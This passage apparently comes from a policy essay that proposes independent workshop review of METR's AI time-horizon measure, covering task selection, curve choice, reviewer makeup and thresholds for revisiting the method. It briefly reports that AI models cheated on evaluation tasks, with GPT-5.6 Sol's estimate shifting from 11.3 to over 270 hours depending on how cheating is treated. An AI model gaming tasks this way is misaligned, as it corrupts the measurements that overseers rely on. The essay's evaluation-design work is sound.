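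METR's time horizon is the best measure on which to try outside review, because outsiders can already check much of the calculation. The review could be a workshop that follows the ICES pattern for fish stocks, with one meeting on the data and another on the statistical model.

The data meeting would decide which tasks belong in the suite. METR attributes January's shift in the trend to having no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The meeting would write one, covering the mix of subjects, the spread of lengths and the reasons for rejecting a task. It would also state what the number does not mean. In a post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) complains that many people overstate its precision and that some take it for how long an AI system can work unaided.

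The workshop would then measure how long skilled people take on the 26 long tasks for which METR had only estimates. Two successful attempts at each would take at least 416 hours of work, which is affordable. Until it had those times, the workshop could treat every task of 8 hours or more as an 8-hour task. When METR (2026) did this, recent models' time horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent.

The second meeting would choose the curve. METR now lets each model have its own slope, but when it tested alternatives by predicting results on each family of tasks from the rest, a curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Reasonable alternatives lower the newest models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent, so the workshop should choose one version and publish the others beside it, as the plaice workshop did with its survival rates. It would also choose one way to treat cheating and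 publish the results under the others, since the treatment of cheating moved the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Finally, it would require METR to run old and new software side by side before switching. When METR moved to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks went from 122 minutes to 164, although the intervals overlap widely.

Six or seven reviewers would be enough. They should include a specialist in exam statistics, a survey statistician from a national office, two working software engineers and an evaluator from a government institute, who would rerun some secret tasks. The engineers should not be peers of METR's staff, as Witkin complains the human testers were. AI companies could submit evidence but not vote. METR's staff would answer questions and run extra analyses, but the chair would come from outside METR. The chair would stop any discussion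 of what a result would mean for a model's release, following the practice in American fishery reviews. A foundation or government could pay, as long as it had no say over the reviewers.

Between workshops METR would keep the method fixed unless one of these things happened:

- The top of a leading model's confidence interval was more than four times the estimate.
- The rule on cheating changed a leading model's estimate by more than a factor of two.
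- Leaving out the public tasks changed an estimate by more than a quarter.
- Retests of older models gave an average gap outside the range from −0.15 to 0.20.

The thresholds are only suggestions, but they would have worked fairly well in 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the top was more than five times the estimate. METR added that model in February, three months before it warned about the suite's upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the rule on cheating in June. Claude Opus 4.6 would also have triggered the rule on public tasks, probably unnecessarily, because its strength on them seems to be real. A company's complaint about a low score would not reopen anything.

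During a review, METR would use a simpler method the workshop had already approved, as ICES arranged for its Faroese stocks. It could report only that a horizon was "at least" some length, and compare the new model with the previous leader task by task.

The timetable is the weak point, because a full ICES review takes more than a year. If horizons go on doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year, from 16 hours to 128. The workshop would therefore have to approve a reserve of harder tasks in advance. Thirty tasks of 128 hours, each with two successful human attempts, would take 7,680 hours, or nearly four years of one person's full-time work, and that figure would keep doubling with the horizon. The reserve should also include tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one such task, scoring philosophical arguments, which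 Kinniment and colleagues added in November. These tasks need human graders, and the workshop would have to bring in people from outside METR, whose own staff did the grading in at least one case.

METR could agree to all this, but nobody could make it keep to the method afterwards. The international network of institutes could host the workshop and publish its report, so that any later departure would at least be public.
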